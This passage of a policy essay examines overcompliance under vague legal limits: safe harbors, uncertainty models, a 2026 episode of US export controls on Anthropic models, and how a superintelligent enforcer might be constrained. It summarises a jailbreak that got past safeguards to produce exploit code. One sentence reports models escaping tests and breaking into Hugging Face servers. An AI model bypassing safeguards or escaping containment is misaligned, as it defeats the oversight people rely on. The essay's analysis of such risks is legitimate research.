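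These figures measure how many requests were doubtful, not how much lawful material was removed, because a request with incomplete paperwork may still concern a real infringement and Google refuses some requests. But Urban, Karaganis and Schofield also interviewed people at online platforms, and some said they removed material even when they doubted the complaint, because they feared liability. The conditions of the safe harbor encourage this overcompliance.

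Users can object by sending a counter notice, in which they must give their name and address, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and swear that the removal was a mistake. The platform must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Few users send counter notices, according to the same study. Someone who has posted a home video may not want to invite a lawsuit from a record company, even if the video is lawful.

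The safe harbor probably also allowed many platforms to exist, since few companies would host millions of strangers' files if they might have to pay for every infringement. Section 512's conditional protection therefore encourages companies to host users' posts but also makes them too quick to remove those posts.

### The case for leaving some doubt

Baker and Raskolnikov cite an accounting firm's survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three-quarters said they would pay more tax in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Saying this in a survey is easier than paying the tax, but the answer fits Baker and Raskolnikov's finding that doubt about the limit itself can leave firms worse off.

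Other kinds of doubt don't do this harm to people who are indifferent to risk. Such a driver doesn't care whether a speeding fine is certain to be 100 or equally likely to be 50 or 150, or whether her chance of being caught varies from day to day around the same average. An enforcer could therefore keep the times of its inspections secret without frightening them away from lawful conduct, as long as they knew the legal limit. Most people dislike risk, though, so the secrecy would do some harm.

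*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* also finds that uncertainty can help people who need approval from a cautious regulator. Suppose a factory captures 50 percent of its waste, and its chance of approval rises by 2 percentage points for every point by which it exceeds the requirement. If the requirement is 45 percent, the factory has a 10 percent chance of approval. If the requirement is equally likely to be 25 or 65 percent, its overall chance is 25 percent, because it has a 50 percent chance under the lower requirement and none under the higher one. Missing the higher requirement by 15 points is no worse for the factory than missing it by one, since it is refused either way.

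This benefit disappears if a refusal leaves the applicant worse off than before it applied, as it may for a taxpayer who then attracts an auditor. Others may not share the benefit either. The factory gains because the regulator may turn out to interpret the law leniently, which its neighbors may not welcome.

Lang argues that uncertainty can benefit society as a whole. An authority often doesn't know how much an act is worth to the person considering it, but that person does. Suppose firms with a market share above 30 percent face a fine of 100 for making an exclusive agreement. The authority's estimate of a firm's share can be up to 10 percentage points too high or too low, with every error equally likely. A firm with a 25 percent share then has a 25 percent chance of being fined, so it makes the agreement only if the benefit is more than 25. A firm with a 35 percent share has a 75 percent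 chance of being fined and needs a benefit of more than 75. If the authority measured shares exactly, the smaller firm would always go ahead, and the larger firm would do so only if the benefit were more than 100.

The doubt therefore discourages low-value agreements just below the line and permits some high-value ones just above it. Lang finds that both changes improve welfare if the authority has chosen the line well. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's case for blurred standards also relies on what individuals know about themselves.

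Neither argument carries over well to an enforcer that guards against catastrophe. Lang's screening depends on a moderate fine. If the fine were 10,000 and no agreement was worth more than 1,000, both firms would give up every agreement, however valuable. Screening also works by letting some people go ahead because they have much to gain. That may be acceptable for exclusive dealing, but a laboratory's eagerness to make a dangerous virus is no reason to allow it. Doubt might still be useful for lesser limits with modest penalties, such as rules on reporting or inspection.

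### What makes an answer worth having

The more severe the penalty, the more reliable an advance answer has to be. Suppose the enforcer has approved a project worth 500, and the penalty for crossing the limit is 1 million. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the enforcer will later change its mind and punish the project, the expected penalty is 1,000, so a careful person will abandon the project even with permission. The permission is worth using only if the risk is below one in 2,000. An SEC letter can be useful without binding the Commission because most securities penalties are bearable, but an enforcer that might destroy a company would need to keep its word almost perfectly.

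The enforcer could still correct a mistake. It could follow the IRS's usual practice and stop the project from then on without punishing the laboratory for what it had already done. The laboratory would risk losing its investment, and the enforcer might offer to cover that loss if it wanted people to rely on its answers.

Answers also have to be quick and inexpensive, or small organizations will go without them. When American cryptographers had to wait months or years for the State Department to respond, graduate students suffered more than large companies. A superintelligent enforcer could presumably answer every inquiry at almost no cost. But if questions were free, someone planning a forbidden act could ask hundreds of them to find a loophole. The enforcer would have to recognize that pattern without treating every persistent questioner as a suspect.

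People are also unlikely to request a ruling if asking can hurt them. A laboratory that wanted to know whether its work was forbidden would have to describe the work, and it might fear that the enforcer would watch it more closely or pass the description to a competitor. The enforcer could promise not to use an honest question as evidence against whoever asked it. It could also publish its answers without names, as the IRS does, so that others could learn where the limit was without asking.

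A safe harbor needs conditions that people can meet without giving up lawful activity. American platforms stay safe by removing whatever a copyright owner complains about, and American software companies once stayed safe by selling weak encryption. Canada's copyright law requires internet companies to forward a copyright owner's complaint to the user concerned, but not to remove anything unless a court orders it. This protects lawful material but leaves infringing material online for longer. An enforcer worried about engineered diseases could not let a suspect experiment continue during a dispute, but it could suspend that experiment, decide quickly and leave the laboratory's other work alone.

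## AI developers and the US government in 2026

In June 2026, the US government offered to tell AI developers, on request, whether a new model was powerful enough to need a security review, although the test would be secret. Ten days later, the government used a different power to make the AI company Anthropic restrict two models it had just released. Developers have since had to judge how voluntary the review really is.

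### A voluntary review

President Donald Trump set up the review in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the process began in April, when Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists objected that the director would both set the standard and decide which models met it, with no outside check. The developer of a covered model could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing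 the model with "trusted partners", organizations the developer and the government would choose together.

Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorized a mandatory license for releasing AI models. That assurance applies only to the review, and another clause left the agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore still restrict a model under export law, if that law allowed it, without contradicting the order's wording.

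### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests to it that looked like hacking.

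At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before it could give any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

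Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on June 30.

| Period in 2026 | Whom the government barred | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
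|---|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Nobody | The public | Selected partners |
| June 12–26 | Foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | Foreign nationals, with exceptions for Mythos 5 | No customers | Approved US organizations |
| From July 1 | Nobody | The public | Approved US organizations, with others to follow |

Americans lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, although the government had barred only foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Even a good check might not have been enough to comply with the rule. If 100 million foreign nationals had tried to use Fable and the check had wrongly admitted one in 1,000, the company would have broken the rule 100,000 times.

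The worldwide shutdown therefore went beyond the letter because Anthropic could not tell its customers apart, so it is poor evidence that the company was trying to stay far from a boundary. Anthropic also kept all its other models online. A company guessing what else the government might dislike could have withdrawn some of those too.

Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. If those checks were reliable, a similar order would affect only foreign users.

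### The security concern

The government did not publish its reasons, so most of what is known comes from Anthropic and press reports. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Mayer Brown describes a wider fear that people could use the jailbreak to access all the model's hacking abilities, and thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis.

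Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and on June 12 officials had a report that someone had bypassed them. They could not have known how much the technique would let people do. They could also easily reverse a pause, which may not be true of the damage from a cyberattack on a bank or a power grid.

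Anthropic's tests suggest that this jailbreak was minor. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) had already pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted, could do this too. If the tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers little. But the tests measure only what one technique achieved, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that works for a wide range of attacks.

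Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February over the military's use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. OpenAI had no such dispute and had signed a contract with the department, but two weeks later officials asked it to limit a new model too. This suggests officials had a broader security concern, though hostility could still have made them quicker to act against Anthropic.

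### What Anthropic agreed to

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic published four:

- It would give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.
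- It would quickly investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and tell the government about them.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and said the list combined existing work with new proposals. It is hard to tell how much the export controls added.

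The company also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, so that the government would lift the controls. Anthropic had concluded that the technique exposed nothing especially dangerous, and it admitted that the classifier would block more of users' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Some of Fable's caution came from Anthropic rather than the government. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they are less likely to miss a dangerous one. Before the June 12 letter arrived, it had already made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

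### Is using a model an export?

Fable stays on its provider's computers, and users send it questions and get answers over the internet. They never receive the software itself, unlike the foreigners who downloaded American encryption programs in the 1990s.

The Commerce Department based its order on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is an odd basis for an order covering every foreign national, including citizens of American allies.

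Commerce also had to show that letting someone use a model amounts to exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does. The export rules still cover releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States, but the department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. Fable's users do not see its code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

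Three advisory opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014 also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, according to Mayer Brown. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. The bill's supporters may think the department lacks this power, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already has.

The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If foreigners can copy much of a model's ability this way, letting them use the model starts to resemble giving it to them. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that the rules do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty,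 reconstruct the source code from it. This answer would be less convincing if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a controlled item. But the department's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such item.

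No court has ruled on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic never sued, and HSF Kramer advised other businesses that cooperation might get them faster and better results. This may be good advice for a company that is losing customers every day, but if every company follows it, the government can keep using a power that a court might strike down.

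### A power without a stated standard

Many critics accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but objected that nobody outside the government knew what would trigger its use of that power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, along with protections against arbitrary use. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an article by Rozenshtein, who argued that the United States had shown it could shut down an advanced model without any legal framework for deciding when it should. Anthropic warned that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing advanced models, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak.

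Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a standard of their own. Anthropic's proposal would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. So far the scale is only a guide to how companies should respond to a jailbreak. If the government adopted such a scale, developers could estimate the risk of a recall before releasing a model.

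The review framework did not settle the question. Officials finished it by early August and described it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on August 4, but said they would not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A day later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include open models.

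Large developers can find out more by asking whether a particular model is covered, but a developer that officials did not brief may not know enough to ask. Semafor reported that people in the industry expected some firms to stay out of the review for this reason, which would leave the government with fewer models to test.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework and related records on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) said the group was seeking only the procedures, the participants and the legal basis, not the classified test. The group narrowed its request later in September. On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold everything it had found. The Information reported the refusal in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

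The government withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the seven-page framework. Another 28 records identified trusted partners, whose names the government said came from companies' confidential customer lists. The government argued that releasing secret material could cause "grave damage to national security".

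Publishing a hacking test could show attackers which abilities worry the agencies most, and developers might train their models to pass it. These are good reasons to keep the test secret, but they apply less well to a description of who reviews a model and how a company can object. The government relied partly on an exemption for classified records, although an official had reportedly implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it since then, or the official may have been wrong.

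### Licensing in practice

OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on June 26. At the government's request, it initially gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In a fuller version of the argument, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, he wrote that no single step had created a licensing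 system but that together the steps amounted to one, because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every later developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached a similar conclusion.

Releasing a product without a required license is illegal, but the government apparently only asked OpenAI to wait, as the European Commission might ask an industry to regulate itself. OpenAI had just seen officials use export controls against Anthropic over a model that worried them, and it had to consider whether they would do so again. It may also have wanted to protect its government contracts, or thought the concern was reasonable. The licensing label fits best if refusing would have led to an order like the one Anthropic received, and nobody has tested that.

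Altman's statement is unusually direct evidence of what a developer would have done without the government's request. It shows that the request delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 by about 12 days. But because OpenAI was asked, this is weaker evidence of the shadow of hierarchy than a developer limiting a model before anyone asked would be.

### Did anyone hold back without being asked?

Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, told the court hearing Protect Democracy's case how the uncertainty affects Legion, the company he runs, which builds products on these models. He was in the middle of four large projects when Fable 5 became unavailable. Since then he has had to consider moving some of his few engineers from new products to backup systems, in case the government withdraws another model. He said he could plan around strict rules if he could read them.

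Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, made a similar argument as an investor. He had built companies under demanding privacy laws, and some of his businesses existed because those laws were public and other firms needed help complying with them. He warned that secret rules favor established companies and that there is no record of the startups people decide not to found. Yet he also said he was about to finance two AI startups and form another company. Both men were supporting a request for faster disclosure, so they had reason to emphasize the harm. Neither named a project he had abandoned.

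It is harder to say whether the large developers changed their plans. A company may delay a model because it expects trouble with the government, fears a lawsuit, or has seen the model fail an internal safety test. OpenAI had its own reason to be careful after July, when models in its internal tests escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced plans for tighter isolation and monitoring.

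The timing and subject of a delay would help separate these explanations. If a failed test caused it, the company's records should date the failure before the decision to delay, and the delay should end when engineers fix the problem. If fear of a lawsuit caused it, lawyers' advice should precede the decision, and any changes should be to features that might lead to claims, such as how a chatbot talks to children. If the government caused it, the delay should mostly affect models that are good at hacking, and should end when officials approve the release, even if the model has not changed.

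The causes can also overlap. A developer that expects government testers to examine its model may run stricter tests beforehand, find a fault and postpone the release. Its records would then show a failed safety test as the reason for the delay, although the company might never have run that test if it hadn't expected the review. Researchers would need to know whether it had planned the test before June.

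The August framework left out open models, so researchers could also compare those with closed ones. If developers began to delay closed models after June but continued to release equally capable open ones on schedule, the review would be a more likely cause of the delays than general worry about safety. The comparison is imperfect, because many developers of open models are Chinese and face different laws. If officials extend the framework to open models, researchers could check whether American developers start to delay those too.

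## What the cases share and what a superintelligent enforcer would change

A Finnish publisher in 1974 and an American AI developer in 2026 both had to guess what a much stronger authority would tolerate. The table compares these two cases with the other eight. The ratings are rough, and several cases had more than one result.

| Case | Gap in power | Clarity of the line | Reasons and appeal | Ability to push back | Result |
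|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European industries | Moderate | Vague threats of a law | Open bargaining | Strong | Brief restraint, or a fight over the rule |
| Legislatures under courts | Moderate | Fairly clear from past rulings | Published reasons; lawmakers can try again | Strong | Mostly up to the line, with some holding back |
| Finland | Very large | Clear treaty, unclear wishes | Few reasons, no appeal | Weak, except on defense | Holding back |
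| Nuclear hedgers | Large | Conflicting red lines | Public threats, no appeal | Moderate | Up to the line |
| Cryptographers | Large | Mostly secret | Slow answers, late help from courts | Moderate | Holding back, with some defiance |
| Chinese writers and websites | Very large | Vague and changing | Rarely any | Weak | Holding back, with some writing at the edge |
| Readers under surveillance | Very large | No ban on reading | Secret programs, failed lawsuit | Weak | Slight holding back, perhaps brief |
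| Banks | Large | Unclear who gets rescued | Rescues are public | Strong for big banks | Relying on the backstop |
| Users of rulings and safe harbors | Large | Clear conditions | Written answers, access to courts | Moderate | Up to the line, but platforms remove too much |
| AI developers in 2026 | Large | Secret | Partial reasons, untested in court | Moderate | Compliance when asked; little evidence beyond that |

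People held back most in Finland, in China and in the American encryption industry. In all three, the authority left unclear what it would tolerate, gave few reasons and could badly hurt anyone who guessed wrong. Lawmakers under constitutional courts went closer to the limit because they could read past rulings and risked only lost time and embarrassment if they were defeated. Banks behaved differently because they expected the authority to help them, so a clearer promise of help would have made them more careless.

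A large gap in power doesn't predict much by itself. The US government was vastly stronger than any Wikipedia reader, but nobody had banned reading about terrorism, and readers' habits seem to have changed little. The nuclear hedgers risked bombing and faced conflicting red lines, yet several came close to building a weapon, probably because they valued the option highly and attacks were rare.

Ten chosen cases cannot prove that any of these four features caused the results. Most are well documented because somebody already suspected that an authority in the background was changing people's behavior. Even if each feature had only two values, they could combine in 16 ways, more than the number of cases. The features also tend to occur together, since an authority that nobody can resist has little need to explain itself.

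Comparisons within a case are somewhat better evidence, because the gap in power stays roughly the same. Finland resisted Soviet pressure on defense, where it could cite a treaty, but gave way on which books to publish and who served in the cabinet, where it had only hints of what Moscow wanted. The treaty may not fully explain the difference, though, because Finns also cared more about keeping the Red Army out than about publishing Solzhenitsyn.

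The gap in power would be larger with a superintelligent enforcer than in any of the ten cases, and people could hardly push back. Its designers could still choose how clearly to draw the line and whether to give reasons and allow appeals. None of the ten cases combines irresistible power with a clear line and a real appeal, so none of them tests the arrangement that would best protect autonomy.

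### Fewer mistakes about the facts

Superintelligence should help most with accuracy. In *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, Kaplow and Shavell (1992) studied why it is worth reducing mistakes about who broke the law and how those mistakes affect the best penalty size. Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both give people less reason to obey the law.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, combine the two effects. Let *p* be the chance that the enforcer examines someone and *f* the fine. Let ε_A be the chance of clearing a guilty person and ε_C the chance of convicting an innocent one. Somebody who would gain *g* from a forbidden act commits it if

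g > (1 − ε_A − ε_C)pf.

Suppose the enforcer examines everyone, clears 20 percent of the guilty and convicts 10 percent of the innocent. A fine of 1,000 then deters only people who would gain less than 700 from the offence. An enforcer that made no mistakes could deter the same people with a fine of 700, and no innocent person would pay it.

Accuracy also helps people whose harmless acts look like forbidden ones. A higher standard of proof discourages fewer harmless acts but also deters fewer harmful ones, whereas Kaplow shows that greater accuracy improves both outcomes. He also points out that the prospect of an investigation can discourage people from harmless acts even if they are sure to be cleared, because defending themselves is expensive. A superintelligence might settle most suspicions without troubling the people suspected, but only if it had already collected a great deal of information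 about them.

More accurate measurements do not tell people where the legal limit is. Suppose a laboratory faces a crushing penalty and believes the limit is somewhere between 70 and 90 units. The enforcer's measurements can be wrong by up to 5 units, so the cautious laboratory runs at 65. If the measurements become perfect, it runs at 70. If the real limit is 80, the laboratory still gives up 10 units because it does not know where the limit is.

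Precise judgments also do little to guide people who cannot foresee them. Suppose an experiment causes harm of 10 half the time and 190 the other half, and the laboratory cannot tell which in advance. One enforcer always charges the average, 100. Another measures the harm exactly and charges either 10 or 190. The laboratory expects to pay 100 under either enforcer, so it makes the same decision. Kaplow concludes that this accuracy is a waste of money when the purpose is to guide behavior. Accuracy becomes valuable if the enforcer shares its forecast of the harm before the laboratory decides.

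### One mandate for the whole world

A superintelligence could write detailed rules and apply standards to individual cases with very little effort. It could write a separate rule for every organism, chemical and computer. But people would still have to learn what the rules required, and a biologist could not read a million of them. Kaplow expects people who act often or have a lot at stake to learn the details, while occasional actors stay fairly ignorant. Under a global code, large companies might therefore work close to the legal limit while small laboratories kept well away from it, as small software firms did with encryption.

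A standard is short enough for anyone to read, but its meaning often depends on shared habits. Kaplow notes that an instruction to observe the rules of etiquette can be very clear in some circles. A global mandate covers people who don't share such habits. A vaccine company, a farmers' cooperative and a defense ministry would probably differ on what counts as an "unreasonable risk".

Kaplow also thinks that lawmakers who worry about chilling harmless acts should usually keep the prohibition aimed at the harm itself and demand stronger evidence. They could instead narrow the prohibition, for example by forbidding an experiment only if someone conducts it in secret. But that condition would let off some people who were clearly dangerous but worked in the open, whereas demanding stronger evidence drops only the weakest cases.

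This advice is hard to combine with a bright line, which usually relies on a simple proxy for harm, such as a quantity of material. The enforcer could publish the limit as a safe harbor and judge anything beyond it by the actual danger. People who stayed below the limit would then know they were safe from enforcement, and those who needed to exceed it could ask.

### Stopping harm at the last moment

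Polinsky and Shavell compare punishing a dangerous act with punishing the harm it causes. In their example, a substandard chemical tank has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. A fine of $1 million for using the tank gives its owner the same incentive as a fine of $10 million for a spill. But the owner is more likely to be able to pay the smaller fine, and risks less on a single accident.

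An enforcer that guards against catastrophe must act before the harm occurs, but a fast one could wait much longer than a government can. Suppose a stock of dangerous material grows by 2 units a day and becomes catastrophic at 100. An authority that needs 15 days to notice and respond must set its limit at 70. One that needs only an hour could set the limit just above 99.9, so almost any amount below the catastrophic level would be legal.

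A superintelligent enforcer could also punish less, since it would need penalties only to discourage carelessness and repeated attempts. If crossing the line usually brought only a refusal, like the Sysop's error message, people would have little reason to stay well back from an uncertain line, as the railroad does.

Being stopped late can still be expensive. Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth 130 if the enforcer lets it finish. With a 25 percent chance of a block at the last step, the project loses 2.5 on average, so a sensible company would not start it. If the enforcer said whether it would block the project before the company spent anything, the project would be worth 22.5 on average. An enforcer that blocks projects only at the last step therefore protects freedom better if it warns companies early.

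An enforcer can safely stop some dangers only by acting early. A second superintelligence might be able to hide or defend itself once it existed, so an enforcer might have to stop it well before it was finished. All four enforcer designs would have to prevent rivals that could overpower the enforcer. The enforcer would therefore probably still need a wide margin in AI research, and many harmless projects would fall inside it.

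### An answer for everyone who asks

A superintelligent enforcer could answer anyone within seconds, which would spare people the delays that American cryptographers faced. But people might also start asking permission for everything. Businesses now request a ruling only if their doubt justifies the fee and the wait. If the penalty were 1 million, even a one-in-a-million chance of incurring it would be an expected loss of 1, which is enough to justify a question that takes a few seconds. Insurers and lenders might then start to demand proof that a company had asked. After a few years, anyone who acted without asking could look reckless, even though the enforcer had never required anyone to ask.

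The questions could also spread beyond the enforcer's mandate. A parliament might ask what the enforcer thought of a tax bill, and opponents of the bill would quote any hint of disapproval. The enforcer could reply that it had no view, but it would have to say this about every tax bill, because if it praised some and declined to comment on others, legislators would soon take its silence as disapproval.

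The enforcer could release a program that people run on their own computers to check whether an act is allowed. They could then get an answer without telling the enforcer what they were planning. But the program would also hide anyone searching for a loophole.

### Whether it would want to be clear

Human authorities are vague for several reasons. Chinese officials are vague to protect themselves from blame, and American officials were vague because they did not want to reveal which foreign messages they could read. An authority with few inspectors may also hope that people who do not know where it is looking will behave everywhere.

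The economist Edward Lazear studied that last motive in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), which uses speeding as a metaphor for school exams. Suppose the police can patrol 10 of a road's 100 miles, and the fine is 500. If they keep the location secret, a driver who speeds on any given mile has a 10 percent chance of a fine, or an expected loss of 50. Drivers who would gain 30 from speeding on each mile therefore obey the limit along the whole road. If the police announce the location, these drivers obey on those 10 miles and speed on the other 90.

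If the patrols are secret, drivers who would gain 80 speed everywhere, because their expected loss is only 50. Announcing which 10 miles are patrolled at least makes them obey there. Lazear therefore recommends concentrated incentives for people who find it hard to do what the authority wants. In schools, this means telling students who find learning hard exactly what the exam will cover.

An enforcer that could watch everything would gain nothing by hiding where it looks. If its designers limited what it could watch in order to protect privacy, it would again have a reason to keep its inspections secret, and a severe penalty would make that secrecy effective. But Lazear's drivers know the speed limit whether or not they know where the police are. The enforcer could likewise publish what it forbids while keeping its inspections secret.

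A superintelligent enforcer might also have a selfish motive for being vague about what it forbids. If it cared only about preventing violations, it would lose nothing when people gave up harmless work, and their caution would save it the trouble of intervening. Its designers would have to give it a reason to value that work. Outsiders could infer something about its motives from whether it was vague about rules it could safely make clear.

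Clear rules are not always safe, because people can design something just as dangerous that the rules do not cover. The enforcer could add a catch-all standard that applied only to deliberate evasion. If it judged intentions accurately, few innocent people would suffer, but innocent people could not relax until they trusted its judgment.

A published line can also reveal which technologies are dangerous. A list of forbidden experiments would tell a would-be mass murderer what to try. The enforcer could hide one dangerous technique among nine harmless ones, but it would then have to forbid all ten. A list of approved methods would reveal less, but anyone with a new method would have to ask for approval, and a refusal would suggest that the method is dangerous.

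This second reason for secrecy is weaker for an enforcer that can reliably stop the act. Governments keep dangerous knowledge secret partly because they may fail to stop someone who uses it. If the enforcer said it could not reveal its limits because people would abuse them, it would be admitting that it might not catch those people.

### A superior who knows everything

Ordinary subordinates keep much of their freedom because their superiors do not know enough to interfere. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). A company's directors may have the right to reject a project, but they often approve whatever the managers recommend because the managers know more about it.

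In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best for them. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior imposes her own choice. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could bring something worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability

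(1 − E)e.

The subordinate's effort is wasted whenever the superior is informed, which happens with probability E. If his favorite project is worth *b* to him, he works until the marginal disutility of effort equals (1 − E)b. If *b* is 0.8 and the total disutility of effort is e²/2, he chooses e = 0.8(1 − E).

| Chance that the superior is informed | Chance that the subordinate finds his own project | Chance that his project goes ahead |
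|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 60 percent | 45 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| 90 percent | 8 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 100 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 100 percent, but she cannot overrule him | 60 percent | 60 percent |

As the superior learns more, the subordinate loses influence both because she overrules him more often and because he stops looking for ideas. The last row covers the case where she cannot overrule him, assuming that her favorite project would give him a quarter as much as his own would. He then finds his own project 60 percent of the time and takes her suggestion otherwise.

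Good advice can weaken initiative even if nobody overrules anyone. If the superior's suggestion were worth three-quarters as much to the subordinate as his own project, the subordinate would find his own project only 20 percent of the time. He might be better off, but he would do much less of the thinking. People who could consult a superintelligence about everything might react the same way.

Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand which acts are wrong, such as embezzlement, and more monitoring improves behavior. Enforcing a backstop enforcer's prohibitions is ordinary monitoring in this sense, at least if the prohibitions are clear. But most of what the enforcer is supposed to leave alone, such as science, business and politics, depends on people finding new projects. This is an argument for letting the enforcer know a great deal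 about forbidden acts and very little about anything else.

People may also keep information from a superior who could use it against them. In the model, subordinates whose interests differ sharply from their superior's are less willing to share what they know if the superior can overrule them. Laboratories might therefore avoid the enforcer's free advice on the subjects where they disagreed with it.

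Human superiors have limited time, which can be useful. A manager with too many employees cannot study every proposal, and Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is good for a company because it makes her promise not to interfere believable. A promise to spend the time playing golf, they note, would not be believable. Urgency also helps subordinates, since a superior with no time to investigate tends to approve what they propose. A superintelligence might never be overloaded or short of time, so something else would have to keep it from overruling people.

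### What could bind it

An employee whose contract gives him the final say can hold the company to it, but nobody could enforce a contract against a singleton. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever if its technology let it prevent every internal challenge. People under a bad government can often emigrate, copy a more successful country or hope for outside help, but Bostrom notes that they could do none of these under a bad singleton.

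Reputation restrains many human superiors. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a patient superior who deals with many subordinates might overrule them only on important matters, because she needs their ideas and they would otherwise stop bringing them to her. German judges have a similar reason for restraint, since they need lawmakers to carry out their rulings. An enforcer that needed nothing from people would lose little by breaking its word.

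The designers of a superintelligent enforcer could try to make it value people's freedom to decide for themselves. It would then have a reason to keep its promises even if nobody could punish it for breaking them. But people would have to trust that the designers had succeeded and that the enforcer would continue to understand freedom as people do. They could not safely test this by waiting to see whether it misbehaved, because once it did, it would be too late to stop it.

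The designers could also restrict what the enforcer knew. If it had sensors only in laboratories and data centers, it could not easily second-guess a school or a newspaper. Its ignorance would be useful in the same way as the overloaded manager's. This would last only as long as the enforcer could not or would not build more sensors.

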